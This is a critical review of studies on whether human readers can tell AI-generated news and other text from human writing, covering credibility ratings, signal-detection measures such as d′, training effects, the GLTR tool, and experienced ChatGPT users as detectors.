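Kreps and colleagues inferred from credibility ratings that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" AI-generated text from human-written text. Other researchers asked readers directly whether a person or a machine had written the text. Readers did somewhat better than guessing with GPT-2's articles, but most have struggled to identify text from later models.

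### From equal credibility to indistinguishable

Readers gave GPT-2's articles and the Times story similar credibility ratings. The inference is that readers couldn't tell which was which, because anyone who could would have rated the machine's article lower.

Similar credibility ratings for human-written and machine-written articles can't show that readers failed to notice the difference. That inference assumes that readers find an article less credible when they know a machine wrote it, which is often false. A reader can suspect that a program wrote a football report and still believe the score. In Ptaszek and Metzger's experiment, authorship labels made little difference to credibility.

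Readers can also believe a journalist wrote a story and still doubt what it says. Some readers in the Cornell study did not find the Times story credible, but probably few of them thought a computer had written it.

The inference also works against the conclusion it is meant to support. The 355M model's articles scored about 17 points below the Times story on average. If similar ratings show that readers can't tell the texts apart, this gap should show that they can. The researchers reason this way in the *Appendix*, where they describe people who read news online every day as "better able to discern the AI-generated text", although these people had only rated it less credible.

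### A study that asked both questions

In the closest independent test, *Perceptions of Human and Machine-Generated Articles* (2021), Tewari, Zabounidis and colleagues also used the 355M model and kept the best of 20 outputs for each prompt. The prompts were the opening sentences of liberal and conservative articles on climate change, vaccination and politics.

Thirty people, mostly university students, each read 12 articles of about 400 words, half by journalists and half by GPT-2. They knew a machine had written some of them. After each article they rated its credibility and said whether a human or "computer software" had written it.

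The readers thought humans had written 47% of GPT-2's articles and about 70% of the journalists' articles. If they had only been guessing, they would have chosen "human" equally often for both.

Two things determine results like these. *Discrimination* is how well readers separate the two kinds of text. *Bias* is a lean towards one answer whatever the text. A reader who always answers "human" will be fooled by every machine-written article and get every human one right, without discriminating at all. Averaging the share of correct answers for each kind of text removes this advantage:

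balanced accuracy = (53% + 70%) / 2 = 61.5%

Guessing gives 50% on this measure, however strong the bias. With 359 judgments, the 95% interval is roughly 57% to 66%. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because each person contributed about a dozen judgments.

Psychologists often use another measure of discrimination, called d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that every text strikes a reader as more or less machine-like, and that the reader answers "machine" when this impression passes some threshold. The impressions form one bell curve for machine-written texts and another for human ones, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve:

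d′ = z(share of machine texts called "machine") − z(share of human texts called "machine")

d′ = z(0.53) − z(0.30) ≈ 0.08 + 0.52 = 0.60

A d′ of 0 would mean that readers could not tell the texts apart. At 0.6, the two curves still overlap heavily. These readers answered "human" for about 58% of the articles, but without that slight bias they would have scored only a fraction of a point higher.

Bias matters much more when readers have no reason to suspect a machine. If the same people, with the same d′ of 0.6, were so trusting that they called only 5% of human articles machine-made, they would catch only about 15% of GPT-2's articles. Most Cornell readers had no hint that a machine might be involved, so they may have been just as trusting. The fact that they didn't mention machine authorship is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't have spotted it.

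Tewari and colleagues also found that readers rated GPT-2's articles less credible than journalists' articles. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median rating was 0 ("neutral") for GPT-2's articles and 1 ("somewhat credible") for the journalists'. This fits the first Cornell survey, in which the 355M model also scored lower than the newspaper.

The gap was wider when the researchers sorted the articles by who readers thought had written them. The median was −1 for articles attributed to a machine and 1 for those attributed to a person. So readers who suspected a machine also tended to disbelieve the article, as the Cornell inference requires, but it is unclear which caused which. A reader might have spotted an absurd claim and concluded that a machine wrote the article, or suspected a machine first and then begun to doubt the article.

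The link may also depend on the subject. Tewari and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment on baseball reports, in which readers responded more favourably when told that software had written them.

### Larger models were harder to spot

Most other researchers who tested readers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 asked only about authorship and left out the Cornell question about credibility. Their results are evidence of whether people can tell machine-written text from human-written text, but not of whether people believe what they read.

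*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested eight models of different sizes. Each model wrote articles of about 200 words from the titles and subtitles of 25 real news stories, and the researchers did not hand-pick the results. About 80 Americans per model judged a mixture of these articles and the human-written originals. The four smallest models were about the same size as the four versions of GPT-2, but OpenAI had trained them on different data.

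| Model | Readers' accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 86% | 83–90% |
| 125M | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350M | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760M | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3B | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7B | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7B | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13B | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175B (GPT-3) | 52% | 49–54% |

Readers' accuracy fell as the models grew, though not at every step, and was close to chance for the largest model. The control was a small model that the researchers set up to write badly. Without it, a score near 50% could mean that readers weren't paying attention. The Cornell surveys had no such control.

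Brown and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, and accuracy was again 52%. Accuracy varied widely among the individual short articles. It was lowest for one about a split in the United Methodist Church, which 12% of readers identified correctly.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared the 1.5B version of GPT-2 with GPT-3. They took local news from 15 newspapers and had each model continue from a headline and first sentence. For each model, 130 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether a human or a machine had written each of five passages of a little over 100 words. They were right 57% of the time with GPT-2 and 51% with GPT-3.

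Readers scored better than chance on GPT-2's articles but not on GPT-3's short ones. The journal's claim was therefore too strong for GPT-2, though it would have fairly described how untrained readers did with GPT-3. All these models are now several generations old, so the scores are not a guide to what readers can detect today.

### Training and visual aids

Clark and colleagues also tried three quick ways of teaching people to spot GPT-3. One group received written advice to look for repetition and factual mistakes and to put less weight on grammar and style. Another practised on three texts and saw the correct answers with explanations. A third practised on pairs of texts that began the same way, one written by a human and one by a machine. The table gives the results for news.

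| Training | Accuracy | Share of "human" answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 66% |
| Written advice | 56% | 63% |
| Practice examples | 53% | 58% |
| Practice pairs | 52% | 54% |

None of these gains in accuracy was statistically significant. Practising on pairs made people more suspicious, cutting the share of "human" answers by 12 percentage points, but it raised accuracy by only one point.

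In a sample of their explanations, untrained readers commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content. Some people took bad grammar as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person. Practising on examples doubled the share of comments about content. GPT-3's mistakes were usually in the content, but noticing it more did not make people reliably accurate.

More thorough practice may work better, at least on GPT-2. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2020) tested the 774M model on web pages of all kinds, not only news. Mechanical Turk workers were right about 50% of the time even on the longest excerpts. University students who had first gone through ten examples as a group were right 71.4% of the time, and the best of them at least 85%.

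The students may already have been more careful or more interested than the paid workers, so the ten examples may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Still, the result shows that an average near 50% in one group of readers doesn't mean the text is impossible to identify.

Readers also became more accurate as they saw more text. They first judged an excerpt of 16 word fragments. The researchers then doubled its length and asked again, until readers had seen 192 fragments, or roughly 150 words. With very short excerpts, most mistakes were machine texts that readers took for human.

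Detection also depended on how the model chose its words. The students were right 64% of the time when it could choose only from the 40 most probable next words, the method OpenAI used for its announcement samples. They were right 71% and 77% of the time under two looser rules. Looser rules let in more unlikely words, which lead to the odd phrases and contradictions that people notice. Changing this one setting can therefore make the same model look easier or harder to detect.

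*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced a tool that can help readers see patterns they would otherwise miss. It colours each word according to how highly a language model ranked it as the next word. Words in the top 10 are green, those in the top 100 are yellow, and less likely ones are red or purple. GPT-2 tended to choose likely words, so its text was mostly green and yellow. Human writing had more red and purple.

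The researchers tested the tool on 35 students in a language-technology class. The students' accuracy was 54.2% on five texts without the colours and 72.3% on five other texts with them. They always did the coloured round second, after a short tutorial, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

The first score is also less impressive than it looks, because three of the five texts in each round came from machines and a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. One of the three was a report by Heliograf, the Washington Post's system for automated sports and election stories. Without the colours, students took Heliograf's texts for real 69% of the time and GPT-2's 51% of the time. Heliograf's reports were legitimate journalism, so a student who trusted one was wrong about who wrote it but not necessarily misinformed about the news.

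### Ordinary readers and newer models

For *Can Humans Tell?*, the most direct recent study of news, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on texts from six models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and several smaller ones. Readers used one slider to say whether a human or a machine had written the text and another to say whether it was legitimate or fake news. The second question is close to the Cornell one, though "legitimate" is not quite the same as "credible".

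Separate sliders for whether a text is machine-made and whether it is legitimate are a good idea, because a reader can think it is both. The two judgments still seem to have been related. The researchers sorted participants into "Skeptics" and "Believers", and the groups differed clearly on both sliders.

Loth and colleagues found no significant difference in authorship scores between human and machine texts (p = 0.38) and concluded that people cannot tell them apart. The test may have been too weak to find a difference, as with the Cornell claim of equal credibility.

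The study may well have missed a real difference, because about 98% of the texts came from machines. If readers saw them in that proportion, only about 46 judgments concerned human writing. The true difference could then be around 0.3 standard deviations, enough for an accuracy of about 57%, which is roughly what Clark and colleagues' readers achieved with GPT-2. So the study is decent evidence that most people are not good at recognizing machine-written text, but it can't show that they have no ability to do so.

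People who said they knew more about fake news also judged authorship more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. This may be another effect of the imbalance. Nearly every text came from a machine, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would score well, even if they couldn't tell the difference.

Some of Loth and colleagues' figures also conflict. They say that each participant judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the total they report. Their sample is not typical of news readers, because three-quarters of the participants were European and two-thirds had a university education.

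Research on other kinds of text has found similar results. Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, covering images, voices and text such as restaurant reviews, student essays and job-related statements. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%.

That count probably understates how well readers did, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers rather than the number of judgments. In one study, two experienced raters identified AI-generated application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the result could not count as clearly above chance because there were only two raters. Still, many of the larger studies also found accuracy close to 50%.

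### Readers who use AI to write

People who work with AI-generated text every day can be far better at recognising it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, used 300 articles. Half came from American publications such as the Associated Press and the New York Times, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each of these from its title and subtitle.

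Five people who often used AI for writing read a first set of 60 articles, some written by humans and some by GPT-4o. They identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Four people who did not use AI for writing identified 56.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. The d′ was a little over 3 for the first group and about 0.1 for the second. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident in their answers as the experienced ones.

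Across all 300 articles, a majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong only once. The inexperienced readers did little better than guessing, although readers in both groups earned $2 per article and had to write a paragraph explaining each decision. Those terms probably made both groups read more carefully than typical survey respondents, so care alone can't explain the gap between them.

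The sample was only five people. The researchers found the first by chance in a mixed group of five, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, which is encouraging but doesn't show how common such readers are.

Their most frequent clue was vocabulary, such as the models' overuse of "crucial" and "testament". They also looked at sentence patterns and at whether all the speakers quoted sounded alike. One of the Cornell readers had liked a GPT-2 article for its "specifics and quotes", so quotations that make some readers suspicious can reassure others.

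These clues depend on how particular models write. One of the five readers did well on GPT-4o but caught only 17% of articles from o1-pro, a later OpenAI model. That reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both often. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the known signs of AI writing, the same reader caught none of its articles, while the other four still caught at least 87%. Newer models have since replaced all the ones in this study, and only another test would show how well the five would do on them.

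Russell and colleagues' readers also knew that they were looking for AI, while someone scrolling through the news usually has no hint that a machine may have written it. An experiment by Kober and colleagues, included in Ramos's review, suggests that such a hint can make a large difference. People who knew that their partner in a text conversation might be a chatbot judged correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no hint. The study had only 21 participants, all women, and concerned conversations rather than news.
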